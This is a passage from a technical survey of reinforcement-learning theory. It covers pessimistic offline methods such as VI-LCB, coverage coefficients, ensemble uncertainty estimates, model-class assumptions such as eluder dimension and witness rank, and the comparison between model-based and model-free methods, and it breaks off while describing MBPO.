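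Chen and colleagues give a version with noisy rewards. Two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0, each reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the log contains N − 1 trials of the better action and one of the worse. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 on average, however large N is. For large N the loss is about 0.16, the probability that the worse action's single observed reward exceeds 1. If there were ten such worse actions, each tried once, the learner would pick one of them 82 per cent of the time.

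The remedy is to subtract a penalty that is large for actions with few trials. For A actions, the learner scores each one by its observed average minus

b = √( 2 log(4A/δ) / (number of trials) ).

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trials of the better action, the penalties are 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the worse. The worse action is now chosen only if its single reward exceeds about 4.1, which happens in about one in 45,000 logs.

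The proof takes one line. With high probability, every true average is within b of the observed one. Writing b∗ for the penalty on the best action,

reward of best action ≤ its score + 2b∗ ≤ score of chosen action + 2b∗ ≤ reward of chosen action + 2b∗.

The loss is therefore at most 2b∗. This bound doesn't include the penalties on the other actions, so the log only has to cover the best action well, however rarely it contains the others.

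### Value iteration with a penalty

The same idea works for sequences of decisions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It works like the plug-in method, with the log in place of the oracle's draws, but each sweep of value iteration subtracts a penalty b(s,a):

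Q(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − b(s,a), 0 },

where V(s) is the highest Q-value in s. For a pair that never occurs in the log, P̂ gives every next state the same probability.

With N for the total number of transitions in the log and N(s,a) for the number from the pair (s,a), the penalty is

b(s,a) = min{ max{ √(L·v/N(s,a)), 2L/((1−γ)N(s,a)) }, 1/(1−γ) } + 5/N,

where v is the variance of V over the next states in the model and L = c·log(N/((1−γ)δ)) for some constant c. This is essentially the Bernstein bonus of an optimistic agent with the sign reversed. An action that is missing from the log gets the value 0, the lowest possible, where an optimistic agent would give it the highest. The penalty changes as V changes, but each sweep still shrinks the error in Q by at least the factor γ, so planning takes about as long as without it.

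For the machine's log, c = 0.05 gives the single fast run the maximum penalty of 5, which lowers the value of running fast to 0. The penalty for running slowly is only 0.011, which lowers its value from 3 to 2.95, so the operator makes the right choice. But the proof requires c to be at least 144. With c that large, even 1,000 slow runs get the maximum penalty, and the algorithm can't rank the two actions because both have the value 0.

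Li and colleagues used c = 0.05 in their experiment, a game in which a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on a coin that lands heads 45 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, VI-LCB had a smaller loss than plain value iteration at every starting balance, and its advantage was clearest with little data. Its loss fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem for problems with a fixed number of steps, like this one, requires c ≥ 16, which is at least 320 times the value used in the experiment.

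### How much of the best policy the data cover

To state a guarantee, one needs a measure of how well the log covers the best policy. Let d∗(s,a) be the fraction of discounted time that the best policy spends on the pair (s,a), from the stated starting distribution:

d∗(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Let d^b(s,a) be the probability that a record in the log is from (s,a). The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

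C∗ = max over (s,a) of d∗(s,a)/d^b(s,a).

Researchers usually call it the single-policy concentrability coefficient. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the log has the same distribution as data from the best policy.

For a machine that starts out broken, the best policy spends half of its discounted time on repairs and half on slow runs. If the log consists of 60 per cent fast runs, 30 per cent slow runs and 10 per cent repairs, the ratios are 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7 for slow runs and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for repairs. The ratio for fast runs is 0 because the best policy never runs fast. C∗ is the largest ratio, 5. If the log contained no repairs, C∗ would be infinite.

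Li and colleagues also define a clipped version of C∗, which replaces d∗(s,a) with 1/S wherever d∗(s,a) is larger. If the data are spread evenly over all SA pairs, as they are with a sampling oracle, and the best policy spends all its time in one state, C∗ is SA even though every pair has plenty of data. With evenly spread data, the clipped coefficient is at most A. It can fall to about 1/S when the best policy spends nearly all its time in a few states and the data are concentrated on them too.

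### The guarantee for VI-LCB

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy from VI-LCB loses at most ε on average over the starting distribution once the log contains about

SC∗/((1−γ)³ε²)

independent transitions, up to a constant and a logarithm. The result holds with either version of the coefficient, for γ of at least ½ and every ε up to 1/(1−γ), so there is no burn-in. With evenly spread data, the clipped version gives SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the same as for the plug-in method with an oracle.

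The proof begins like the one for two actions. The loss is at most

2/(1−γ) · Σ d∗(s) b(s,π∗(s)),

which contains only the penalties on the best policy's own actions. By the definition of C∗, the log has at least about N·d∗(s)/C∗ records of the best action in state s. The main part of the penalty there is then at most √(C∗v(s)/(N·d∗(s))), leaving out logarithms. Averaging over states and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

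√(C∗/N) · Σ √(d∗(s)v(s)) ≤ √(C∗/N) · √(S · Σ d∗(s)v(s)).

The last sum is at most about 1/(1−γ), by the same bound on the variance along a path that removed a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the oracle setting. Multiplying by the 1/(1−γ) in front gives a loss of √(SC∗/((1−γ)³N)), and solving for N gives the result. The values again depend on the same data as the transition frequencies, which Li and colleagues handle with a leave-one-out argument.

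For the problem with a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, suppose half of the log comes from an expert who follows the best policy and the other half from anyone. Every d^b(s,a) is then at least half of d∗(s,a), so C∗ is at most 2. The formula gives 2 · 10¹⁰ transitions, which is 1/500 of the number of entries in the transition table and one fifth of what the plug-in method needs with an oracle. Fewer transitions are enough because the other nine actions don't have to be tested in every state, but the guarantee covers only the average over starting states. If the expert had supplied only one record in a thousand, C∗ could be 1,000, and the formula would give 10¹³ transitions.

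The table compares the guarantees for this log with C∗ = 2, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Transitions needed | Optimal for | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier VI-LCB, with a Hoeffding penalty | SC∗/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | no ε | 2 · 10¹⁴ |
| Q-learning with a Hoeffding penalty | SC∗/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | no ε | 2 · 10¹⁴ |
| Q-learning with a penalty and variance reduction | SC∗/((1−γ)³ε²) + SC∗/((1−γ)⁴ε) | ε ≤ 0.01 | 2 · 10¹³ |
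| VI-LCB, with a Bernstein penalty | SC∗/((1−γ)³ε²) | every ε | 2 · 10¹⁰ |

The earlier version of VI-LCB, which Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed in 2021, used fresh data in every sweep. Reusing the whole log in each sweep removes one factor of 1/(1−γ) from the required sample size, and the Bernstein penalty removes another.

The constants are as large as in the oracle setting. The leading constant in the proof is 21,000c, or about 3 million. With the logarithmic factor included, the theorem requires about 4 · 10¹⁸ transitions in the example, which is 400,000 times the number of table entries.

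No method can improve on this growth in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example in which S − 1 states give a reward of 1 per step. Each has two actions, one of which keeps the agent there slightly longer. An agent that leaves usually ends up in a state where it receives 4/7 per step forever. The policy will start in the S − 1 good states, but only a fraction 1/C of the log comes from them, so each of their state-action pairs has about N/(2CS) records. Telling the two actions apart takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) records of each, so the log needs on the order of SC/((1−γ)³ε²) records in total. In this example, C∗ lies between C and 2C.

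Real logs usually consist of whole episodes, in which each record depends on the one before. For episodes of H steps with transition probabilities that vary from step to step, Li and colleagues split the log in two and use one half only to decide how many records to keep from the other. This makes the remaining records almost independent. The method then needs SC∗H⁴/ε² transitions, which is again optimal up to logarithmic factors.

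### What the log cannot reveal

VI-LCB does not require C∗ as an input, but a user needs C∗ to judge whether the dataset is large enough. C∗ depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

Li and colleagues use a two-step problem to show that no method can reliably estimate C∗ from the log alone. In the first step, the agent chooses between a familiar action, which leads to a reward of 1 with probability ½, and an unfamiliar one, which leads to the same reward with an unknown probability q. The log has K episodes, each of which uses the unfamiliar action with probability 1/K. If q is below ½, the familiar action is best and C∗ is barely above 1. If q is above ½, C∗ is K. But the unfamiliar action has a 37 per cent chance of never occurring in the log. The data then contain no information about q, so with 1,000 episodes C∗ could be either 1.001 or 1,000.

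With the constants from the proof, VI-LCB still gives the user an estimate of its policy's value that is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. If the estimate is 40, the policy earns at least 40, but the best policy might earn 41 or 90. Even this lower bound is unproven when the constant is as small as the one in the gambling experiment.

### Ensembles in place of counts

A penalty based on counts doesn't work for continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, so neural methods use an ensemble instead. They train several networks f₁, …, f_M on the same data from different random starting weights, and measure how far the predictions spread around their average f̄. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula

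u(s,a) = (1/M) · Σ ‖f_m(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖².

Ideally, the networks' predictions are similar where the log has plenty of data and differ elsewhere. Two methods from 2020 established the approach. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts an uncertainty estimate of this kind from the reward at every predicted step. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends a rollout in a heavily penalized state as soon as the predictions differ too much.

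The VI-LCB proof works because the penalty is at least as large as the model's error in the value of the next state. Disagreement among networks is not guaranteed to be that large, since networks with the same design and data can all make the same mistake. Experiments therefore have to test whether disagreement tracks the true error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the ensemble in RWM-U, a method that uses a penalty like MOPO's and is designed for a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, the ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but was far too small. If disagreement measured the error correctly, about 68 per cent of errors would be within one standard deviation, but only 4.6 per cent were. To reach 68 per cent, it would have to be 6.6 times larger for one-step predictions and 31 times larger over 100 steps. A user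 can correct a constant factor by giving the penalty more weight, but not one that grows along the rollout.

The ensemble's design is part of the reason. Its five members share 89 per cent of their parameters, and the released code feeds their average prediction back to all of them, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 per cent. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of the undersized penalty on a policy's performance is unknown. The data came from one robot on flat ground, and the released model may have been trained on the same episodes.

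Disagreement doesn't always rank errors this well either. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports on five networks that predict image features. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from policies carrying out the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. This is a serious weakness for offline learning, because the penalty is meant to discourage actions unlike those in the log.

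Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured errors in the predicted physical position of a block that a simulated arm pushes across a table. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead, but over a long rollout, ranking errors by disagreement was hardly better than chance. When they made the floor slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its earlier level while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. The theory of offline learning assumes that the log comes from the environment in which the policy will run, so it doesn't cover such a change, though a robot may well encounter one in practice.

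Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks' inputs. The networks received the arm's own velocity and made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. This was true of every member, so a more varied ensemble probably wouldn't help. Their ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5 per cent as many steps as the original model, although they also tested the original model's use of this information.

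### Learning without a penalty

Even a perfectly sized penalty can make the agent miss a better action. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) consider two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and another that is missing from the log. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the familiar machine forever, even if the other one always pays. This is consistent with the guarantee for VI-LCB, because C∗ is infinite when the best action never appears in the log.

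Their algorithm, NEUBAY, treats each network in the ensemble as a possible version of the environment and trains a policy with memory to do well on average over all of them. When deployed, such a policy can try the unfamiliar machine a few times and keep playing it only if it pays. If the machine is worse, the policy loses a little reward by trying it. This changes the problem, because the policy keeps adapting after training. The approach wouldn't suit a user who can't risk even a short trial of a dangerous action.

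NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but only to decide when to end a rollout. For this, disagreement has to rank predictions, not measure their error, and Singh found that it ranked them well. NEUBAY's rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. Long rollouts make the learner depend less on its value estimates, which tend to be too high for actions outside the log. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. On 33 standard datasets, Ni and colleagues found NEUBAY on par with the leading conservative methods overall and better than any earlier result on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets, as the slot machine example suggests.

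*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also drops the penalty. Its model predicts the result of several actions at once, which makes uncertainty harder to estimate. The method instead trains a second network to imitate the actions in the log, samples several action sequences from that network, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The method is cautious because it considers only actions that resemble those in the log.

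It is hard to say whether neural methods with a model do better than model-free ones on fixed data. Li and colleagues cite MOPO and MOReL as evidence that they do, but those results are from 2020. Many later comparisons used D4RL, a collection of datasets for simulated robots and mazes that also supplied many of NEUBAY's tests. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024, so a tie there may only mean that both methods are near the maximum score. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a model-free method on both D4RL and OGBench, a newer and harder collection, but it lists only model-free methods for comparison, so its results can't show whether a learned model would have helped.

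## Choosing a class of models when the states are too many to count

There are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades. If each picture counts as a state, no computer could collect the SA/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions that the plug-in method needs. For a robot whose joint angles vary continuously, S is infinite. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the matching lower bound applies to any method that must work for every possible transition table. Learning from fewer samples requires assuming that the environment belongs to a smaller class of models.

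Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true model. Under this assumption, the bounds for a class of M models typically contain log M instead of S. A model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ forms, so log M is about 11,000, however many states there are. Transition tables also form such a class, but each table has S²A parameters.

### Three anchors for infinitely many states

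Suppose the repairable machine has a wear level w, which can be any number from 0 (new) to 1 (worn out). After a run, the next wear level is drawn from the distribution for a new machine with probability 1 − w and from the distribution for a worn-out machine with probability w. After a repair, it is drawn from a third distribution, which doesn't depend on w. The machine has infinitely many states but only three unknown distributions.

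In general, a linear model with d features has the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)ψ_d(s′),

where the learner knows the features φ but not the functions ψ. For the machine, d is 3. The features of running are (1 − w, w, 0) and those of repairing are (0, 0, 1).

In *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, Cui and Yang analysed the plug-in method for such models with a sampling oracle. They assume there are d "anchor" state-action pairs, and that the features of every other pair are a weighted average of the anchors' features, with non-negative weights. The machine's anchors are running it new, running it worn out, and repairing it. The learner draws N next states from each anchor and fills in every other row by mixing the anchors' observed frequencies with the same weights. The row for running at w = 0.3, for example, is 70 per cent of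 the new machine's frequencies plus 30 per cent of the worn-out machine's. With negative weights, some estimated probabilities could be negative.

Planning in this model gives an ε-optimal policy after a total of about d/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, up to constants and logarithms, for any ε up to 1/√(1−γ). No method can do better in the worst case. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the formula gives 30,000 transitions for the machine with infinitely many wear levels. As with tables, the plan can be good even if the estimated rows are inaccurate. Estimating them accurately would take a number of samples proportional to S.

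The leave-one-out argument from the oracle setting makes a single state absorbing, which isn't enough here because the draws from one anchor affect every row that mixes it in. Cui and Yang instead build a second model that uses the true distribution P_k for anchor k and adds u·λ_k(s,a) to every reward, where λ_k(s,a) is the weight of anchor k in the row for (s,a). If u = γ(P̂_k − P_k)V̂∗, the added reward exactly offsets the change in the rows, so the second model has the same optimal values as the estimated one. The draws from anchor k again matter only through one number, u, whose possible values a grid can cover.

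Without anchors, Cui and Yang still prove a bound proportional to d, but it includes an unspecified power of the effective horizon. With or without anchors, someone has to supply correct features.

### Keeping every model that fits

For classes with no linear structure, the learner can compare models by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, analysed a standard method of this kind. They assume that the rewards are known, that each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The method repeats four steps:

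1. Run the current policy for one episode and add its transitions to the data.
2. For each model in the class, add up log P(s′|s,a) over all observed transitions.
3. Keep every model whose total is within β = 4 log(KM/δ) of the highest.
4. Among the kept models, find the model and policy with the highest predicted value, and use that policy in the next episode.

Suppose the operator of the original machine considers nine possible breakdown probabilities for fast running, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and the truth is 0.5. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold β is about 48. If half of the fast runs end in a breakdown, the rule drops 0.1 after 95 fast runs, 0.2 after 217 and 0.3 after 555. Until 0.3 is dropped, the most favourable surviving model has a breakdown probability below ⅓, so the operator keeps running the machine fast. After that, the most favourable model has a probability of 0.4, and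 the operator switches to running slowly. The threshold serves the same purpose as the bonus in UCBVI, but the rule doesn't count visits to states.

### From likelihood to regret

The guarantee also depends on how often a model can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong about what comes next. The eluder dimension measures this. Let the error of a model at a state-action pair be the squared Hellinger distance between its next-state probabilities p and the true ones q,

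h² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, for each pair, some model in the class has a total error of at most 1/(KH) on all the earlier pairs but a larger error on that pair. For a transition table, d_E is at most SA because each pair can appear only once. A repeated pair's error would already be part of the earlier total, so it could not exceed 1/(KH).

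Wang and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, the true model is always among those kept. The prediction is therefore optimistic, as with UCBVI, so the regret in an episode is at most the predicted value of the agent's policy minus its true value.

The likelihood rule also guarantees that any kept model has a total error of at most about log(KM/δ) on past data. But the regret depends on its error in the next episode, and here the eluder dimension comes in. Apart from about d_E·log(KM/δ) exceptional episodes, each of which costs at most 1, the chosen models' errors in the episodes they were chosen for add up to at most about d_E·L, where

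L = log(KHM/δ) · log(KH).

What remains is to turn errors in probabilities into errors in value. If a next-state value has variance v, replacing the true distribution by one at squared distance h² changes its average by at most about √(v·h²) + h². When all next states are worth nearly the same, even a poor model predicts the average well. Summing over steps and episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the square root of (total variance × total error), plus the total error. As in the earlier proofs, the variances along a path add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most ¼ here, so H appears only in the logarithms. The regret is at most

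√(d_E · L · Σ Var_k) + d_E · L,

up to a constant, where Var_k is the variance of the total reward under the policy in episode k. If transitions are deterministic, only the second term remains.

The bound no longer depends on S, but it still takes many episodes to become informative. For the class with 1,000 parameters, with d_E = 10, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the trivial bound of K only after about 3.6 million episodes, leaving out the constant. For a neural network with a million parameters, this would take at least a thousand times as many.

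The general bound is also looser on tabular problems. Its leading term is S^1.5·A·√K in the worst case, compared with √(SAK) in the best bound for fixed transition probabilities. With S = 100 states and A = 10 actions, the ratio is 316, so guaranteeing the same average loss takes 100,000 times as many episodes.

Given a fixed dataset, the learner keeps the models that fit it and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case predicted value across them. Wang and colleagues bound the learner's loss by √(C·Var·log(M/δ)/K) + C·log(M/δ)/K, up to a constant, where K is the number of logged episodes and Var is the variance of the total reward under the best policy. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all the models, of a model's error where the best policy goes to its error on the log. As long as every model that is wrong where the best policy goes is also wrong somewhere in the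 log, the log needn't contain the states that policy visits, which helps when states are images, since these rarely repeat.

### Why containing the truth is not enough

Even when a class contains the true model and log M is small, learning can take an impractical number of episodes. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that works like a combination lock. In an episode of H steps, the agent chooses H − 1 actions and then receives a reward of 1 with probability ½. One secret sequence of actions raises that probability to ½ + ε, and the class has one model for each possible sequence. With 20 steps and ten actions to choose from at each step, the class has M = 10¹⁹ models and log M is only 44. But any method needs on the order of 10¹⁹/ε² episodes, because trying one sequence gives no information about the others.

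The witness rank, which Sun and colleagues introduced, captures this difficulty. Take two models m and m′ from the class and a step h. The agent follows the policy that is optimal in m until step h, then takes the action that is optimal in m′. The misfit of m′ is

W_h(m,m′) = the largest value, over a set of test functions f, of (average of f(s,a,r,s′) according to m′) − (true average).

If the test functions are all functions with values between −1 and 1, the misfit is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, averaged over the states the agent reaches. The average Bellman error B_h(m,m′) uses a single test function, r + V_{m′}(s′), where V_{m′} is the optimal value function in m′. It therefore measures only errors that affect the predicted value.

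The misfits form a matrix with a row for each m and a column for each m′. The witness rank at step h is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries each lie between the corresponding entries of κ·B_h and W_h, for a chosen κ between 0 and 1. A technical condition also limits the size of the matrix's factors. W is the largest witness rank over all steps. Each row stands for one way of reaching step h, so the rank is roughly the number of different policies the agent must run to expose every wrong model. The rank is at most S for a transition table, but it grows exponentially with H for the combination lock.

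Sun and colleagues' algorithm runs the policy of the most optimistic surviving model. If the policy earns about what the model predicted, it must be nearly optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm finds a step where the prediction was wrong, collects more data there with random actions, and discards every model with a large misfit. When total rewards are at most 1, it needs about

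H³W²A · log(M·F/δ) / (κ²ε²)

episodes, up to further logarithms, where F is the number of test functions.

### An exponential advantage for models

For finite tables, Q-learning needs more samples than model-based methods by at most a power of the horizon. Sun and colleagues found problems where the gap between model-based and model-free methods is exponential. They call a method model-free if it never sees the state itself, only the values that a given set of functions assigns to it. The functions can be candidate Q-functions, candidate policies or both. Strehl and Li's earlier definition, based on memory, wouldn't work here because it is specific to tables.

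Their construction is another lock, with H − 2 two-way switches. The agent sets the switches one at a time, and the state records the settings so far. In the last transition, the symbol for each wrong switch changes to a 2. The agent receives a reward of 1 if there are no 2s and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2^(H−2) combinations gives one model.

A learner that sees the state can try any combination and see from the final symbols which switches were wrong, so it opens the lock on the second attempt. A model-free learner receives the optimal Q-functions of all the candidate models. In the final state, these functions all equal 1 if the lock is open and 0 if it is not. In earlier states, their values depend only on the settings so far, not on the true combination. So the learner finds out only whether the whole combination was right, and with 30 switches there are about a billion combinations to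 try.

The result depends heavily on which functions the learner receives. Sun and colleagues show that a few episodes are enough if the learner also receives the Q-functions for some artificial rewards, such as a reward for switch 5 not showing a 2, because these functions reveal the whole state. Adding them makes the set of functions only 3(H − 2) + 1 times as large. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the definition requires the learner's set to contain only the optimal Q-functions of all the candidate models, whereas practical neural networks can represent far more functions than they need. They add that the argument relies on a reward that appears only at the end. A practical Q-network also takes the raw state as input, so the theorem doesn't show that such a network would fail on the lock.

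The comparison also makes a stronger assumption for the model-based learner. If the class contains the true model, the corresponding Q-functions include the true optimal one, but a set of Q-functions can include it even when no one has a correct model.

### Steering a linear system

A less artificial comparison uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the action u is a list of m numbers. The system moves according to

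x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t + noise,

with unknown matrices F and G, and the agent tries to keep a quadratic cost low. A model and a Q-function take about the same amount of memory here, so any difference in samples has to come from something else.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, first compared two ways to evaluate a fixed linear policy from T steps of data. The model-based plug-in method uses least squares to estimate how the system moves under the policy, then computes the value function from that estimate. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly. On a family of test problems with n state variables, the plug-in method's squared error falls like n²/T, the best rate any method can achieve, while the model-free method's error is at least of order n³/T. With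 30 state variables, the model-free method needs about 30 times as much data. Dong and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the feedback in each transition, which gives n numbers about the dynamics but only one about the value.

Tu and Recht also compared how well the methods find a good policy from N runs of T steps. The model-free method was policy gradient, which adds random noise to its actions and then raises the probability of the changes that preceded low costs. It can subtract a "baseline", an estimate of the expected cost, from the observed cost to reduce the influence of chance. The table shows, up to constants, how many runs each version needs relative to the plug-in method when n = 10, m = 5 and T = 100.

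| Method | Excess cost after N runs | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | nm/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | at least T²n³m/N | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | at least Tn²m/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function | at least nm²/N | 5 |

Tu and Recht give policy gradient the exact value or advantage function. In practice, the agent would have to learn that function from data, so the last two rows understate policy gradient's disadvantage. Again, no method can improve on the plug-in rate by more than a constant factor.

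However, these rates hold only as N grows without limit, and policy gradient uses one particular sequence of step sizes. The problems are also unusually easy, since actions carry no penalty and the best policy cancels the current state. The true system is linear, so the plug-in method's model class contains it.

### Simple rules with complicated solutions

Whether realizability is a reasonable assumption depends on how complicated the true model is compared with the best policy and its values. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a game with n lights. Each action switches any two lights, and the agent earns a reward when all the lights are off. The optimal value is positive only if an even number of lights is on. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the rules with few gates, but it would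 need exponentially many to compute whether an even number of lights is on. This result applies only to shallow circuits, because counting the lights one by one is easy.

Dong and colleagues found a similar gap with a single state variable s between 0 and 1. One action doubles s and drops the whole-number part. The other does the same but adds 2^(−H), where H is the effective horizon. The reward is about 1 when s is at least ½. Doubling shifts the binary digits of s to the left, and adding 2^(−H) lets the agent change a digit that will determine its reward many steps later. The best policy looks at digit H + 1 and takes the second action if it is 0. For H = 20, this policy switches between the two actions about two million times as s goes from 0 to 1, while the graph of the transition function has at most three straight pieces per action. Even a policy that earns 92 per cent of the best reward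 needs exponentially many pieces, so networks with a fixed number of layers and moderate width cannot represent it.

Planning can add complexity that the Q-function lacks. Dong and colleagues prove that looking k steps ahead in the model before using a Q-function can produce a policy with 2^k times as many pieces as the Q-function has.

A value function can also be simpler than a model. Dong and colleagues point out in a footnote that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict yet have no effect on rewards. For example, if a robot works next to a television, a complete model of its camera images has to predict the programme, but its value function need not depend on what the screen shows.

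Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the model is easiest to represent, the policy is harder and the value function is hardest. They prove this for particular families of problems. For evidence beyond those families, they fitted networks of several sizes to data from agents trained on four simulated robots. The error was always largest for the Q-function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the model's transitions and rewards. Zhu and colleagues had found the same order for Q-functions and models on five simulated robots.

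These experiments favour the model in two ways. The networks saw joint positions and velocities instead of images, so they didn't have to predict a television's picture. And a robot moves only slightly in one time step, so a network that copied the current positions would predict the next ones fairly well. The results suggest that models of robot joints are easy to represent, but they don't establish whether the same is true for models of camera images.

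Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compare planning in a shared model with imitating an expert when an agent has many tasks. In their example, the best action changes 2A times as a number describing the task varies. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree below A in that number can't reproduce all the changes, however much data it has, while the planner's description of the dynamics and rewards doesn't grow with A. For finite tables, they also show that the planner's loss doesn't depend on the number of tasks. However, their bounds guarantee an advantage over imitation only above roughly H⁴SA/ε tasks. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, that is 160 million tasks, though the true threshold may be much lower.

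### Enough data, too much computation

A simple model can be very hard to plan in. In one of Feng and Zhong's problems, the state contains a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. The agent can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula is true. The model is simple because setting a variable and checking a formula are both easy. But the best first move depends on whether the formula can be made true, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. An agent that knew the rules perfectly would need no data, yet no known algorithm could find its best first move quickly for every formula.

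Sample complexity doesn't measure computation time. Value iteration is fast on a finite table, and the linear-quadratic regulator has an efficient exact solution, but the general methods have neither advantage. The fourth step of Wang and colleagues' method searches over all surviving models and all policies together, and the class in the example has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ members. Sun and colleagues say that their algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation, because choosing the most optimistic surviving model is a difficult optimization problem even for tables. Their theorems show that the data contain enough information to find a good policy, but not that a computer could find it in a reasonable time.

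### When no model in the class is right

Suppose even the best model in the class has transition probabilities whose absolute errors sum to as much as η in some rows. By the simulation lemma, planning in that model loses at most γη/(1−γ)², and more data can't reduce this bound. With η = 0.02, the bound is 0.4 at γ = 0.8, where values go up to 5. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, almost twice the largest possible value of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

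The loss can be large. Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step and breaks for good once in 100 steps on average, and a class of models in which it never breaks. The total error in the transition probabilities is 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the model values the machine at 100, but its true value is about 50. If the operator could earn a safe 0.9 per step instead, worth 90, the planner would still choose the machine and lose about 40. Likelihood can't rank the models after the first breakdown either, because they all assign breakdowns zero probability.

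If the class doesn't contain the true model, the proof for optimistic planning fails at its first step, because the true model can't be among those the agent keeps. Sun and colleagues say that realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true model, can be relaxed but not dropped. For an arbitrary class, any method may need exponentially many samples to match the best policy that the class provides. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue in their monograph by concentrating on finite tables. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings.

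When every model in the class is wrong, the source of the data also affects which one fits best. Suppose a workshop has two types of the repairable machine, with γ = 0.8 as before. Fast running breaks type A with probability 0.1 and type B with probability 0.7, but the class allows only one breakdown probability for both. If 90 per cent of the recorded fast runs are on type A, the best fit is 0.16, and the planner runs every machine fast. This is the right choice for type A, but on type B it earns 2.08 instead of 3. If 80 per cent of the machines are type B, the average loss is 0.73, and recording more runs in the same proportions would not change it.

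Data from the learner's own policy can improve the fit where it matters. Wang and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell (2012) with showing that a learner that combines logged data with data it collects itself can get good guarantees by fitting a model and planning in it, without optimism or pessimism. In the workshop, new fast runs would come mainly from type B. Once there are about 70 per cent as many new fast runs as old records, the fitted probability passes ⅓ and the planner switches to running every machine slowly. The average loss falls to 0.23, all of it from type A machines that should be running fast. Removing that remaining loss would require a model class that distinguishes the two types.

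## Training a neural-network model and counting what it saves

No useful sample-complexity guarantee covers the neural networks that people train as models today, so researchers measure the savings by giving several agents the same number of real interactions and comparing their scores. An agent with a model usually differs from the others in more than the model, such as in the size of its networks and the number of updates per interaction. Judging how much the model saves first requires knowing what each agent uses it for.

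### Short rollouts as extra training data

Model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, adds a model to soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, describe this procedure:

1. Fit seven networks to all the real transitions so far. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
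2. Take one step in the real environment and store the transition.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random. From each, let the current policy choose actions and the model predict the results for k steps, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on predicted transitions.
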